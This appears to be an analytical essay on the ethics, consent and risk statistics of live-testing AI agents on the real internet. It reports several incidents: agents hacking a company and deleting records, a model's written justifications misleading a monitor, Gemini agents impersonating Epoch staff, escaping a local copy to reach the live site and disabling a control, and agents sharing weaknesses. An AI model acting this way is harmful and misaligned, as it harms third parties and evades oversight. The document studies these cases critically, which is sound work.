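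Li and colleagues point out that if the chance of failure can change arbitrarily from one run to the next, past runs provide no information about future ones. Testers can correct for a change, such as a different mixture of tasks, by giving some results more weight, but only if they know about the change.

An estimate based on one model can be badly wrong for the next. After the incidents, Anthropic built a simulated hacking exercise and ran it 150 times with Mythos 5. The model took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of the runs, compared with 22% for the earlier Opus 4.7 and about a third for the later Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic warns that these percentages are probably inflated, because the software running the exercise tried to provoke bad behaviour. Still, using Opus 4.7's result to predict Mythos 5's would have given a figure nearly four times too low.

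Ordinary tests can also miss important differences between two versions of one model. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with exercises that rewarded it for accepting that a task was impossible, and another without them. The version without them did slightly worse in safety tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Staff found that version more usable, and Anthropic chose it for release. The company now considers it a mistake to have left the exercises out, and their absence probably contributed to the model's unusually bad conduct.

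The same model can behave differently under different conditions. When Anthropic re-ran parts of Opus 4.7's attack with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Before release, Anthropic had never tested the model on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real world and could not be solved within its limits. Even a thousand runs of other exercises without incident would have revealed little about what the model would do in this one.

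### Harms that nobody noticed

A run counts as clean if nobody found any harm in it. If the tester's checks catch only half of harmful runs, the upper limit on the rate of harmful runs after 1,000 apparently clean runs doubles from 0.3% to 0.6%. If they catch one in ten, it rises to 3%. In general, the limit is 3 divided by the product of the number of runs and the share of harmful runs that the checks detect, but testers rarely know that share.

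Anthropic's fourth incident is an example. The company's first search, which used an AI agent to find the relevant records, missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Staff found them in August while preparing material for outside investigators. The wider search found no further incidents of similar or greater severity, which is reassuring, but it relied on software to choose 9.2 million transcripts and on Claude to review them.

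Automatic checks may also miss the worst cases more often than the mild ones. Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems on the record of Mythos 5's attack, and the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The model's written claims that everything was simulated had misled it. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. A model that writes convincing justifications could therefore do more harm and still have fewer of its actions flagged.

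### Frequency and severity

Suppose a million errands include 1,000 false bookings, each of which takes someone ten minutes to cancel, for a total of about 167 hours. One attack in the same million errands that takes 10,000 hours to repair would do about 60 times as much damage, yet it would barely change the overall rate of harmful errands. A test of 1,000 errands would almost certainly miss the attack and so greatly underestimate the average damage per errand.

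Testers can count serious harms separately, but they will find few or none. AISI found no serious harm in its 122 runs, so the rule of three would put the upper limit on the rate of serious harm at about 2.5% if the runs had been independent. But if testers count attempts that nearly succeeded as harmless, they leave out some of the best evidence from the test.

The severity of an incident may also become clear only later, without changing the number of incidents counted. In an assessment after its July account, Anthropic added that Opus 4.7 had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records at the company it attacked.

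## Consent from the people and organisations an agent meets

A developer that doesn't know how often its agents will cause harm can still ask the people who might be harmed for their consent. In drug trials, for example, volunteers agree to take a treatment whose side effects nobody fully knows, and they can refuse or drop out. Getting consent is harder with agents, because a tester often doesn't know beforehand whom an agent will meet.

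### The Menlo principles

The Belmont Report of 1979 set out three principles for medical and behavioural research in the United States. According to Bit by Bit's *Four principles*, it is the intellectual basis of the Common Rule, the federal regulations that institutional review boards (research ethics committees) enforce. *The Menlo Report* (2012), which is guidance with no legal force of its own, adapted the three principles to research on computers and networks and added a fourth. The US Department of Homeland Security published it after ethical failures in computer security research. According to Finn and Shilton's *Ethics governance development* (2023), computer scientists, lawyers and government funders developed the report, drawing on past controversies.

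Suppose that during a live test the choir's agent finds the booking page missing and emails the community centre's volunteer at her private address.

Respect for persons means that people decide for themselves whether to take part in research, once they understand what it involves. The volunteer had no such choice, because she could object to the email only after reading it. The Menlo Report extends this principle to people who are affected by research without being its targets, so it would cover her even if the developer argued that it was studying the agent and that she was never a research subject.

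Beneficence means avoiding harm where possible and weighing any remaining harm against the likely benefits. One email takes a few minutes of the volunteer's time, and she may worry about how a stranger found her address. The benefit is that the developer learns its agent tracks people down when a page is missing. But the developer could have learned this with a simulated inbox, so the harm was avoidable.

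Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who benefits from it. An agent looking for people to email will mostly find those who publish an address, such as volunteers at small halls and maintainers of free software. They would receive most of the test emails, while the developer and its customers would be the first to benefit.

The added principle, respect for law and public interest, requires researchers to check what the law allows, be open about their methods and results, and answer for what they do. The developer could meet part of this by making sure every email includes the company's name and a way to reach a person there. If the agent signs with an invented name, the volunteer can't hold anybody to account.

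### Why ethics boards miss these tests

Many tests of agents never come before an ethics board. The Common Rule mainly covers research that federal agencies conduct or pay for, so it usually doesn't apply to a company that tests its own product with its own money. The company can set up an internal board, but it decides what that board sees.

Even at a university, an ethics board may conclude that a test is not research on people. The Common Rule defines a human subject as a living individual about whom a researcher obtains information, either by interacting with that person or by using identifiable private information. A tester who records whether an agent completes a booking collects information about the agent. If the tester also studies how the agent handles a volunteer's reply, the volunteer arguably becomes a subject, but a board could reasonably disagree.

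Boards also review plans, which an agent may not follow. AISI did not foresee that its agents would approach real people, so it could have told a board in good faith that its test involved no contact with the public. A board would learn more by asking what the agent can reach than what the researchers intend.

When a board does treat a test as research on people, it can still waive consent. Under the Common Rule, the research must carry no more than minimal risk, roughly the risks of everyday life, and must be impracticable to carry out without the waiver. Where appropriate, the researchers must also give people relevant information afterwards. It is hard to show that an open-ended live test meets the first condition, because earlier runs without harm don't rule out rare but serious harm. The test also fails the second condition if a simulation would answer the same question.

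Researchers have reasons not to ask for a strict review. *Applying Ethical Principles to Information and Communication Technology Research* (Dittrich, Kenneally and Bailey, 2013), a companion to the Menlo Report, notes that researchers face pressure to publish, get tenure and deliver what they promised in grant proposals, and that these incentives can conflict with ethics. AI companies probably face similar pressure because they compete to release models.

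### Facebook, Linux and Reddit

Researchers had experimented on unwitting people online well before the agents of 2026. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) described an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users. For one week in January 2012, Facebook left some positive posts out of one group's news feeds and some negative posts out of another's. People who saw fewer positive posts then used fewer positive words and more negative words in their own posts, and the reverse happened in the other group. The effects were tiny, at most about one word in a thousand.

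The paper claimed that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data policy when they opened their accounts. Critics replied that accepting such a policy does not mean agreeing to an experiment on one's mood, and that the policy did not mention research until four months after the experiment. The journal, *PNAS*, published an expression of concern, which said that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the Common Rule, but that users may not have had a proper chance to consent or opt out. Cornell University's review board had decided it did not need to review the work, because Facebook had run the experiment and Hancock, who worked at Cornell, had seen only the results.

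The bioethicist Michelle Meyer and several colleagues defended the study in *Nature*, arguing that Facebook adjusts what people see all the time and that anyone who objects to the experiment should object equally to the company's ordinary practice. They feared that the outcry would lead companies to stop publishing their experiments while continuing to run them. Their comparison is a good argument against judging research more harshly than business, for agents as well as for news feeds, but it doesn't show that either is acceptable without consent.

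Wu and Lu, at the University of Minnesota, wanted to know whether someone could slip security flaws into Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, by hiding them in small, apparently helpful changes called patches. In August 2020 they sent a few patches under invented names to the programmers who maintain Linux. By their own account, three contained deliberate flaws. The researchers planned to point out each flaw as soon as a maintainer approved the patch, before anyone could add it to Linux. They did not consult the university's review board beforehand because they did not regard the work as research on people, and the board later agreed that it was not.

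*On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software via Hypocrite Commits* describes an experiment in which Wu and Lu, at the University of Minnesota, sent deliberately flawed patches to Linux maintainers. They explained that they had not asked permission because the maintainers would then have been looking out for bad patches. In April 2021, after another member of their research group had sent more patches that looked suspicious, the senior maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman banned contributions from the whole university. Linux developers then reviewed 435 earlier contributions from people at Minnesota. The great majority were sound, but 39 still needed correction, with no sign that the faults were deliberate. The Linux Foundation's technical advisory board found that maintainers had caught or ignored every invalid patch in the original experiment. Wu and Lu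 withdrew the paper and apologised for wasting the maintainers' time.

The University of Zurich's experiment most closely resembles what today's agents do. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers posted more than 1,700 AI-generated comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million members, where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments. In some comments, the AI posed as an invented person, such as a rape survivor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, a second model guessed the reader's age, sex, ethnicity and politics from their past posts so that the model writing the reply could tailor its argument. The researchers' draft paper reported that the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human ones. No journal has published the result, and the researchers later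 decided not to seek publication.

The researchers told the Reddit forum's moderators about the study only after they had finished it. They argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible, that a person had checked every comment for harm before posting it, and that the public needed to know how persuasive AI could be. The moderators answered that members had come to the forum to talk to people and had not volunteered for an experiment. Reddit's chief legal officer called the work "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level".

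An ethics committee reviewed the Zurich project in advance. According to the university, the committee advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. The advice was not binding. The moderators said the researchers later switched to personalised arguments without going back to the committee.

The Zurich researchers also falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent. Without that claim, a well-trained model might have hesitated to invent a trauma to persuade a stranger. Anthropic mistakenly told its model that its hacking exercises had no internet access, which similarly gave the model a reason to treat real people as part of an exercise.

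### Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI

Trajectory Labs, an AI safety company, wanted to see whether agents would take unsanctioned actions when they could not complete a task. In October 2026 it asked agents to find the official answers to problems from FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics questions. According to Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni*, there were ten problems and none of them existed. Trajectory Labs repeatedly instructed the agents never to stop or give up. It says that the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon with Google's built-in safeguards switched on, and that nobody told them to break into a website or impersonate anyone.

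FrontierMath belongs to Epoch AI, a non-profit research organisation, and the agents could use its real website. Trajectory Labs had not asked Epoch's permission. According to GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?*, about 40 agents began searching the site on 20 October for administrators' login details and restricted records of models' results on the benchmark. Punto Informatico puts the number at 80, which may include some agents that never probed the site.

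Epoch noticed the unusual traffic and set up an "agent hotline" for the agents to message its staff. In three hours the agents sent 487 messages and made 36,411 requests to a decoy part of the site. In some messages they posed as real Epoch employees, and in others as engineers or auditors who needed the benchmark's data. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* adds that a later investigation found more than 200 attempts to reach the restricted records and one attempt to attack a database.

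Those totals partly reflect Epoch's own response, since the agents could not have sent 487 messages without a hotline. The hotline was still a sensible way for Epoch to find out what it was dealing with. But at 30 seconds per message, a staff member would need about four hours to read them all.

The next morning, staff at Trajectory Labs learned what had happened from the agents' transcripts and told Epoch. The two organisations agreed to continue on a local copy of the website. On 23 October some agents recognised that they were working with a copy and got past several successive restrictions to reach the real site or its contents. Agents had also started exchanging messages about weaknesses they had found, much as OpenAI's agents had done earlier in the year.

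From 26 October, Epoch agreed to take part in further experiments, knowing that the agents could use the internet. The agents reached its live systems again, made more than 65,000 requests to the decoy, and resumed their attempts to break in and to impersonate staff. Trajectory Labs then moved them to closed environments with no network. There, the agents tried to switch off a fake control that appeared to be blocking their access, and TecnoAndroid reports that they succeeded in all three completed runs. On 2 November, Trajectory Labs halted all tests of this kind until it had assessed the risks and added safeguards.

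Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports that the agents did not access any private data. According to IT之家's *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 安全测试失控*, Trajectory Labs admitted that it had tested without the target's consent and relied too heavily on the model's built-in safeguards. It also said that the field has no common safety standard for such tests and that it had begun to write one. Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini* reports that the company now recommends strictly isolated environments even for tests unrelated to hacking.

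The agents' persistence is unsurprising, because they were given an impossible task and told never to give up. A person given the same instructions might also start to bend the rules. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how often Gemini agents attack websites during ordinary tasks. But Trajectory Labs designed the task to tempt the agents into misconduct, so it had more reason than most testers to expect some, and it needed to contact only one organisation beforehand.

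### What Epoch agreed to

On 20 October, Epoch had agreed to nothing. By 23 October it had agreed to tests on a copy of its site, so when agents reached the real site, they violated the only arrangement it had accepted. Epoch didn't knowingly accept contact between the agents and its live systems until 26 October, and that agreement doesn't excuse the earlier contact.

The agreement of 26 October was unusually well informed. Epoch had watched the same kind of agent for several days, had its own records of the traffic and employs AI researchers. It also had an interest in the results, because people who cheat on FrontierMath make the benchmark less useful. Few website owners are in such a good position. If a tester asked the community centre for permission to send 40 persistent agents to its booking page, the volunteer would have little idea what she was agreeing to.

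Even so, Epoch did not independently verify which models had taken part, and the only evidence that they were Gemini agents comes from the tester, Trajectory Labs. If a tester used a more capable model than the one it had described, or switched off a safeguard, the test would differ from the one the website's owner had agreed to, and the owner would not know.

Epoch could give permission for its own website, but it's less clear that it could consent for the employees whose names the agents used. An employer can ask staff to tolerate a lot during a security test, but a person whose name appears on a false message to a colleague may reasonably want a say. A similar problem arose at Hugging Face. DT Next's *How OpenAI’s Rogue AI Agents Tried to Trick a Robot Detector* reports that OpenAI's agents tried to search and download private messages from the company's internal chat, though it is not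 clear whether they succeeded. A company that agreed to such a test would be exposing its employees' conversations as well as its own data.

Epoch also could not consent for anyone outside the organisation. During the October tests, an agent used another company's web service, and nobody had asked that company for permission. An agent with access to the whole internet can always leave the website whose owner agreed to the test, so testers need technical limits as well as the target's permission.

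Consent to research normally includes the right to withdraw. In Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), Anthropic describes its review of Mythos 5's conduct in AISI's test, where the agent had pressed a maintainer to accept malicious code. The company found it "very difficult" to turn the model away from the attack, even after telling it that the developers were real. A person who asks such an agent to stop may therefore be unable to stop it. The tester has to give people a way to reach someone who can end the run if they are to have a real right to withdraw.

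### Asking the whole internet

The usual objection to requiring consent is that nobody can obtain it from the whole internet. If testers needed everyone's permission, they could never run a live test, and nobody could run a search engine. Someone who publishes a page expects strangers, and increasingly their software, to read it. Requiring a signed agreement before an agent looks up a choir's rehearsal times would be excessive.

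Most live tests need only a small part of the internet. Trajectory Labs had one target. Writing to the owners of ClawBench's 144 live websites would have been tedious but possible. Some owners would refuse or never answer, so the testers would have fewer websites, probably those with more cooperative owners. That would weaken the research, but medical researchers accept a similar limitation when patients decline to take part in a trial.

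The design of some tests makes consent impossible. The Associated Press reports that on 18 July Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, where the agent submitted a form falsely claiming that it might have information about a case. The site marked the message as spam and never forwarded it, so little harm followed, but a detective could have spent days on it, and a victim's family might have heard about a new lead. Anthropic couldn't have asked the owner of every randomly chosen page, but it could have let the agent read random pages and submit forms only on sites whose owners had agreed.

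Testers can make the same distinction in most live tests. Publishing a page is a fair sign that the owner accepts ordinary visits, as long as the agent follows the site's rules and doesn't overload it. It is a much weaker sign that the owner will accept false bookings. A person whose address appears on an old CV has given no sign that she wants to take part in an experiment.

The Minnesota researchers had a different objection, that asking for consent would have spoiled the result. Any test of whether people notice a deception has this problem. Companies that hire outsiders to test their security deal with it by having a few managers agree in advance without telling the rest of the staff. The researchers could have asked senior Linux maintainers to approve a test at some point in the following six months, without telling the reviewers when. The reviewers would still have lost some time, but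 people responsible for the project could have set limits or refused.

Most tests of agents don't need deception. The centre's website handles a booking the same way whether or not the volunteer knows about the test.

### Substitutes for asking each person

When a tester can't ask everyone, it can use weaker protections, several of which the earlier experiments tried or neglected.

| Substitute | Can an outsider refuse in advance? | Whom it fails to protect |
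|---|---|---|
| The target's agreement | The target can | Everyone else the agent reaches |
| Community approval | Only the community as a whole | Members who disagree, and visitors |
| Disclosure during contact | No, but people can choose how to respond | Anyone who never sees the notice |
| Opt-out | Yes, if they know about the test | People who have not heard of it |
| Debriefing | No | People the tester cannot identify |

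The target's agreement protects best when an agent stays in one place. Community approval suits communities that already have a way to decide such things, as Wikipedia does for bots and r/changemyview did through its moderators and rules. Moderators can't really consent to manipulation on behalf of 3.8 million people, many of whom have never heard of them, but they can refuse, and they can warn a researcher about harms that an outsider would miss. In the Zurich experiment, the community had in effect already refused through its rule on AI comments.

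Disclosure takes little effort, and if the email stated that an AI was writing to her as part of a test, the volunteer could at least decide not to answer. The agents that wrote to Epoch claimed to be its staff, so leaving disclosure to the agent is risky. A tester should instead have ordinary software add the notice to every message after the model has generated it. A notice doesn't help groups like the table-tennis club, which lose a slot without receiving a message.

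An opt-out puts the work on the wrong person if few people know about the test. The owner of a hobby site can't opt out of an experiment she has never heard of, and she would have to repeat the process for every developer. An opt-out works better as a single signal that all developers respect, such as the robots.txt file that many websites already use to tell crawlers which pages to avoid. Even then, developers must be able to keep their agents off the sites that opt out. Trajectory Labs had agreed to keep its agents on a copy of Epoch's site and tried to block the real one, but some agents reached it anyway.

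Debriefing comes too late to give anyone a choice, though it lets people repair damage, delete what an agent left behind or complain. It can also be slow. After the startup Parse found nearly a million shortened web links that OpenAI's agents had created between 9 and 13 July, OpenAI told reporters that it expected its review and its notifications to affected third parties to take months because of the number of cases and the need to verify each one. A company that learns of an intrusion months later may no longer have the records to investigate it. A tester that keeps a list of everyone its agents contact could write to them the same day.

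None of these substitutes fully replaces consent, and they work better together. A tester with the community centre's permission, a notice on every email and a telephone number that somebody answers would have treated the volunteer reasonably well, though she might still wish the agent had not found her home address. The more serious the possible effect, the less these substitutes can justify. A notice is probably enough for a polite question about a hall, but it would not have justified sending a maintainer malicious code.

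### Simulated posts and willing strangers

Some tests avoid the problem by involving no outsiders. *Agent Meltdowns*, for example, used simulated email, so the researchers could count messages to strangers without anyone receiving them. Testers can also simulate public posts. On WebArena's imitation forum, an agent can publish a comment, see it appear on the page and carry on as if other people could read it.

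OpenAI had already studied persuasion using the same Reddit forum, with less intrusion. It took existing posts from r/changemyview, had models write replies on a closed system and asked human evaluators to compare them with replies people had written. The forum's moderators cited this design as evidence that the Zurich researchers had an alternative. OpenAI's study still used members' posts for a purpose they probably had not expected, but it did not deceive anyone into a conversation.

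A closed test of this kind can't show everything that the Zurich researchers wanted to know. Paid evaluators comparing arguments may react differently from a person defending her own opinion, and a simulated volunteer won't ring the secretary to complain. For such questions, testers can recruit people who know what they are joining, as *Agents of Chaos* did. A developer could also pay a few hundred people to lend it an email inbox or a small website for a month, and tell them that agents might contact them, without saying when. Their reactions would be somewhat less natural than those of people who suspected nothing, but they would be real people who had agreed beforehand and could leave.

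## When it is right to expose others to an unknown risk

Most of the people an agent might affect never get the chance to agree or refuse, so a developer needs another way to decide whether it is right to put them at risk. Suppose the developer of the choir's agent has a new model, and nobody has checked how well it can break into websites or manipulate strangers. The developer wants to run the agent on errands for a week with open access to the web, to see what it does before a million people use it.

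### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a new technology but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people and businesses depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes his summary: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

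In the new agent's first week, the developer knows very little about it but can withdraw it with a single command. A year later, the developer will have many complaints from hall owners to learn from. By then, other companies may have built products on the agent, and the community centre may have given up its telephone line because most bookings come from software, so the agent would be harder to withdraw.

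More laboratory work can't fully solve this. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and build it into social and economic life. OpenAI's case for iterative deployment rests on similar reasoning, but Collingridge drew a more demanding conclusion. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* reports that he wanted decisions about technology to be "corrigible", so that people could discover a mistake quickly and correct it cheaply. He called the cost of correcting a mistaken decision its "control cost". When nobody knows that cost in advance, he preferred options with low fixed costs, and he advised keeping alternatives open.

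By this standard, a week's test is much better than a launch to a million users. But Collingridge's examples were large projects such as nuclear power stations, high-rise buildings and the US space shuttle. His warning signs were long lead times, large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure. A test of one agent has none of these, yet the agent could publish somebody's private data in its first minute, and no later decision would make the data private again. Starting small therefore protects outsiders only if the developer can undo each step.

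Genus and Stirling also point out that Collingridge doesn't say how to identify in advance the people a technology will affect. This is a serious gap for an agent that may go anywhere on the web.

### What Microsoft should have foreseen about Tay

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that would pick up people's habits of speech by talking to them on Twitter. Within 24 hours Tay was posting racist, sexist and anti-Semitic messages, and Microsoft shut it down.

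Peter Lee, speaking for Microsoft, said the company had prepared by building filters, running studies with diverse groups of users and stress-testing Tay under various conditions. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* adds that Tay had prepared responses on some sensitive political topics. Lee blamed the episode on a coordinated attack by users who had found a vulnerability.

Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) argue in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* that Tay's developers should have expected it to behave in ways they hadn't anticipated, even though they may not have anticipated this particular risk. In their view, software that learns from the public always has this kind of vulnerability, so "ignorance of a program's future behavior is no excuse".

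A developer could never be sure it had met a duty to expect the unexpected, but the duty is useful when it leads to precautions that work whatever the surprise is. Miller and colleagues argue that with proper human monitoring in the first 24 hours, the public would have seen none of the offensive messages and the attackers would not have known whether they had succeeded. Microsoft could have monitored Tay this way without predicting what it would say. The paper also compares Tay with Candid, a social network whose learning software scored people's posts and held back the worst. Each mistake by Candid's software affected one person's post, and the software published nothing of its own.

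The paper concerns "learning software", which changes its own program in response to its interactions. Most of today's agents fall outside that definition, because their models stay fixed while people use them. But one of the paper's main reasons for extra care is that developers can't trace learning software's behaviour back to its code, and they can't reliably do so for a large fixed model either. Agents also change their behaviour in response to what they read, as those on the German wiki did when they found one another's notes.

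Miller and colleagues go too far when they call it reckless to release software without a clear sense of all the ways it might develop. Nobody has that clear a sense of any capable agent, so their standard would rule out even the smallest live test. A more workable standard is that the less a developer can predict about an agent, the less it should let the agent do to other people. The developer in the example knows almost nothing about its new model but proposes to put hardly any limits on what it can do.

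Microsoft had promised to bring Tay back only when the company could better anticipate malicious users. Five days later, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Microsoft released Tay again by mistake while testing it. This second accident was more ordinary, because anyone testing a chatbot can foresee that it will post in public if its public account is still connected.

### Sixteen conditions for a fair experiment

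Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, starts from Collingridge's dilemma and asks when it is acceptable to learn about a technology by using it on society. He calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience operating it to readily judge its social benefits and risks. By this definition, Google's computerised glasses were experimental, while a new bridge of a familiar design is not. A technology can also be familiar in one respect and experimental in another. For example, more than fifty years of nuclear power provide very little evidence about storing its waste for 10,000 years. Similarly, a browser agent with an untested model is experimental even though browser agents are no longer new.

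Van de Poel compared three codes of research ethics (the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the Common Rule) and adapted their requirements to technology. The table groups his 16 conditions by underlying principle and applies them to the week of open access.

| Principle | Conditions | The new agent |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | No other reasonable way to learn; monitoring that respects privacy; readiness to adapt or stop; containment of risks; gradual scaling up; flexibility; no damage to resilience | Falls short at once if the developer hasn't tried a replica; open access leaves little containment |
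| Doing good | A reasonable expectation of social benefit; clear responsibilities | Plausible, especially if the developer shares what it learns |
| Respecting autonomy | People know about the experiment, can influence it and can withdraw; a democratically legitimate body approves it | Mostly unmet, since nobody knows whom the agent will meet |
| Justice | Protection or special benefit for vulnerable people; fair distribution of hazards and benefits; harm that is reversible or, failing that, compensated | Depends on whether the developer can find the people it harms |

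Van de Poel takes the condition about resilience from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued that societies need the capacity to cope with surprises as well as protection against the dangers they expect. On much of the web, volunteers provide that capacity. A test that exhausts a wiki's only moderator leaves the wiki less able to deal with the next agent, even if the first one did no lasting damage.

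Van de Poel asks for approval by a democratically legitimate body rather than consent from everyone affected, which would let any one person veto benefits to all the others. He relies on his other conditions to stop a majority from sacrificing a few people. The approval requirement suits a town considering a new power station better than it suits an AI agent. An American developer's agent may affect a German wiki and a Polish programmer in the same hour, and no elected body represents everyone it might reach.

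Van de Poel describes his conditions as obligations that stronger moral reasons can override, and warns against using them as a checklist. That is sensible for a general framework, but it lets a developer decide that its own need for information is reason enough to override them. The conditions protect outsiders better when someone other than the developer makes that judgement.

### A decision with numbers

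Van de Poel leaves out the usual requirement that benefits outweigh risks, because people rarely know enough about an experimental technology to calculate either. A calculation can still show what the decision depends on.

Let the information from the live test be worth 10 to everyone combined. A bad outcome, such as an attack on a real company, costs 1,000 and has probability *p*. Holding no test at all is worth 0. On average, going straight to the live internet is worth

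10 − 1,000*p*.

The developer could first spend 2 on a replica that catches 80% of the cases that would have gone badly. When the replica reveals a problem, the developer cancels the live test, which avoids the harm but also gives up the information. The developer therefore gets the information with probability 1 − 0.8*p* and suffers the bad outcome with probability 0.2*p*. The whole plan is worth

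−2 + 10(1 − 0.8*p*) − 1,000(0.2*p*) = 8 − 208*p*.

The two plans are equally good when 792*p* = 2, which means *p* is about 0.25%. Above that, using the replica first is better. If the replica catches only 20% of bad cases, the same steps give 8 − 802*p*, and the threshold rises to about 1%.

| *p* | Straight to the live test | Replica first, catches 80% | Replica first, catches 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
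| 0.1% | 9.0 | 7.8 | 7.2 |
| 0.5% | 5.0 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| 1% | 0 | 5.9 | 0.0 |
| 2% | −10.0 | 3.8 | −8.0 |
| 5% | −40.0 | −2.4 | −32.1 |

With the good replica, some kind of test is worthwhile until *p* reaches about 3.8%. The poor replica is never the best choice, because the developer does better to go straight to the live test when *p* is below 1% and not to test at all when *p* is above 1%.

The quality of the replica therefore matters as much as whether the developer uses one. If the model detects that the replica is a test and behaves better there, the developer may believe the replica catches 80% of bad cases when it really catches 20%. At *p* = 2%, the developer would expect its plan to gain 3.8 on average, but the plan would really lose 8.

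### What the sum leaves out

The developer doesn't know *p*. If it could say how likely each value was, it could use the average, because the formulas are linear in *p*. For example, if it thought 0.1% and 1.9% equally likely, it could use the 1% row of the table. But for a model whose abilities nobody has measured, the developer has little reason to choose those two values or to consider them equally likely.

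Earlier clean runs are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. They might show that the agent does serious harm in at most 0.3% of errands, but *p* is the risk of the whole test. If the week includes 100 independent errands, a 0.3% risk on each gives a 26% chance of serious harm at least once.

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* discusses one response, which is to decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable whenever nobody can state them precisely. A developer that considered anything from 0.1% to 1.9% possible would then use 1.9% and start with the good replica. If it couldn't rule out 5%, it wouldn't run the live test at all. This rule protects outsiders from optimistic guesses, but people can still disagree about the highest probability that should be taken seriously. The cost of 1,000 is also a guess, and if the true cost were 10,000, the threshold for using the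 good replica would fall to about 0.025%.

Some losses are also irreversible, but the calculation counts them the same as reversible losses of equal size. If an agent damages a company's servers, staff can rebuild them and the developer can pay the bill. If it publishes a patient's medical records, money may compensate her but can't restore her privacy. When such a loss is possible, waiting has an advantage, because a developer that uses a replica this month can still go live next month but can't undo a leak.

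Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, explains why averages are a weaker guide to rare disasters. If compulsory seat belts cut a region's expected deaths from 400 a year to 300, luck evens out over many accidents and about 100 more people will survive each year. He contrasts this with a single choice between a 0.1% chance that 50 people die and a 10% chance that one person dies. The first option has the lower average, at 0.05 deaths against 0.1, but nobody can know that it will cause fewer deaths on this occasion. Similarly, the false bookings that AI agents make even out over a million errands, but the harm from a single attack on a hospital may not.

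The sum also combines gains and losses that belong to different people. At *p* = 0.2%, going straight to the live test is worth 8.0 and using the good replica is worth 7.6, so by this measure the live test is better. If the developer keeps all the benefit and outsiders bear all the harm, the live test gives the developer 10 and outsiders lose 2 on average. With the replica, the developer gets about 8 and outsiders lose 0.4 on average. Choosing the live test therefore gives the developer about 2 more and increases the average loss by 1.6 for outsiders, who gain nothing. A developer that counted only its own results would never use the replica, whatever the value of *p*.

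### Hansson's rule for fair risks

Hansson uses the example of a gas leak in a factory to object to judging risks only by expected deaths. The manager can send in the only qualified repairman, who will stop the leak but has a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas and expose 10,000 neighbours to a 0.1% chance of death each. Sending the repairman minimises expected deaths, at 0.9 compared with 10 for releasing the gas. Hansson argues that a rational person could still refuse to send him because it would be unfair to him.

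He therefore begins with the person at risk. Everyone has a right not to have others put their health or property at risk, but sometimes other reasons override it. Hansson tries out five rules for when that happens, each of which fixes a fault in the one before:

1. **The benefits to anyone outweigh the risk.** This would let the developer burden the table-tennis club for its own profit.
2. **The benefits to the exposed person outweigh the risk.** This would forbid almost all driving, because a pedestrian gains nothing from a particular stranger's car journey.
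3. **People may also share a risk that benefits each of them.** You may drive near me if I may drive near you. But the rule doesn't allow people to exchange different kinds of risk.
4. **The risk belongs to a social system that works to the exposed person's advantage.** I may live near a factory that makes your medicine while you live near one that makes mine. But a society could give one class all the dangerous jobs and make its members only slightly better off than they would be outside society.
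5. **The system must also be equitable.** The exposed person must receive a fair share of the advantages.

The table-tennis club might accept some risk from agents under the last rule, because its members may use agents themselves and every user's agent imposes small burdens on other people. The owner of a twenty-year-old hobby site who never uses an agent has much less to gain. A developer could make the exchange fairer by publishing the faults it finds, paying for repairs and not repeatedly testing agents on the same small sites.

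Hansson calls the rule preliminary, and it is hard to apply to an unknown risk. Nobody can show that a system works to the site owner's advantage without some idea of how it may harm her. A guarantee of compensation partly solves this, since she won't lose much money even if the developer's estimate is wrong. It helps far less with harms that money can't repair. The rule therefore gives much stronger support to a test whose worst effects a developer can reverse and pay for than to a week of open access.

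In *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, Hansson (2018) proposes that the analysis begin by asking who is exposed to a risk, who benefits and who decides. When the secretary risks her own money on an errand, she has all three roles. In the live test, the developer decides and benefits, while the hobby-site owner is only exposed. A public body such as AISI has a better claim to expose others to risk, because it tests to protect the public, which includes the people it exposes. But that didn't make it fair for a few software maintainers to face most of its agents' attacks.

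### Precaution and its critics

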